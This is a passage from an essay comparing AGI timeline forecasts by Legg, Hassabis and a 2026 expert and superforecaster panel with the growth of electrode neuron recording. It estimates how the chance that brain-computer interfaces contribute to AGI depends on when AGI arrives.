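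*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, gives much later dates. Its panel included AI experts and people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, known as superforecasters. They estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answers were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

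| Forecast | Years left from December 2026 | Growth in neurons recorded with electrodes, doubling every 5.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | About 1 | 1.1 times |
| Hassabis, AGI | 2 to 3 | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Superforecasters, 90th-percentile professional | About 20 | 14 times |
| Experts, 90th-percentile professional | About 23 | 21 times |

If Legg or Hassabis is right about when AGI will arrive, BCIs have almost no time to bring it closer, and Neuralink might still be waiting for permission to sell its implant when AGI arrives. If the panel's dates are right, a company could run several recording programmes one after another and learn from each. If Schons's optimistic date is also right, a human brain emulation might arrive at about the same time as AGI.

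The disagreement is partly about definitions, because minimal AGI is a much lower standard than outperforming top professionals in every desk job. But the two sides' forecasts are still incompatible, because Legg has said that full AGI should follow minimal AGI within three to six years, which would probably put the panel's milestone in the early 2030s.

AGI forecasts deserve the same suspicion as neurotechnology forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Hassabis and Legg also work for a company that gains from excitement about AI. But they can see systems that outsiders cannot, and the panel answered in April and May, before some of the year's most impressive AI results. Kurzweil forecast both technologies with the same faith in exponential trends. His 1999 forecast of human-level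 AI by 2029 now looks close to what Hassabis expects, while the bloodstream robots he predicted are nowhere near ready.

The case for BCIs depends heavily on how far away AGI is. In the middle case above, the first four steps multiply to 3.4%. If AGI is only a few years away and the timing step has a 2% chance, the whole route has about a 0.07% chance. If the panel is right and the timing step has a 70% chance, the figure rises to 2.4%, about 35 times as high. More time can't raise it above 3.4% unless one of the other steps also becomes more likely.

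Step 4 would probably become more likely if AGI takes until 2050. The most likely reason for AGI taking that long is that training ever larger models on text, code and human feedback stops producing such big gains. Developers would then get less for their money from the methods that brain data has to beat. Doubling the probability of step 4 to 40% would raise that of the whole route to 4.7%. BCIs therefore have their best chance of contributing to AGI if current methods stall, and Zador and colleagues recommend brain research as insurance against that same situation.
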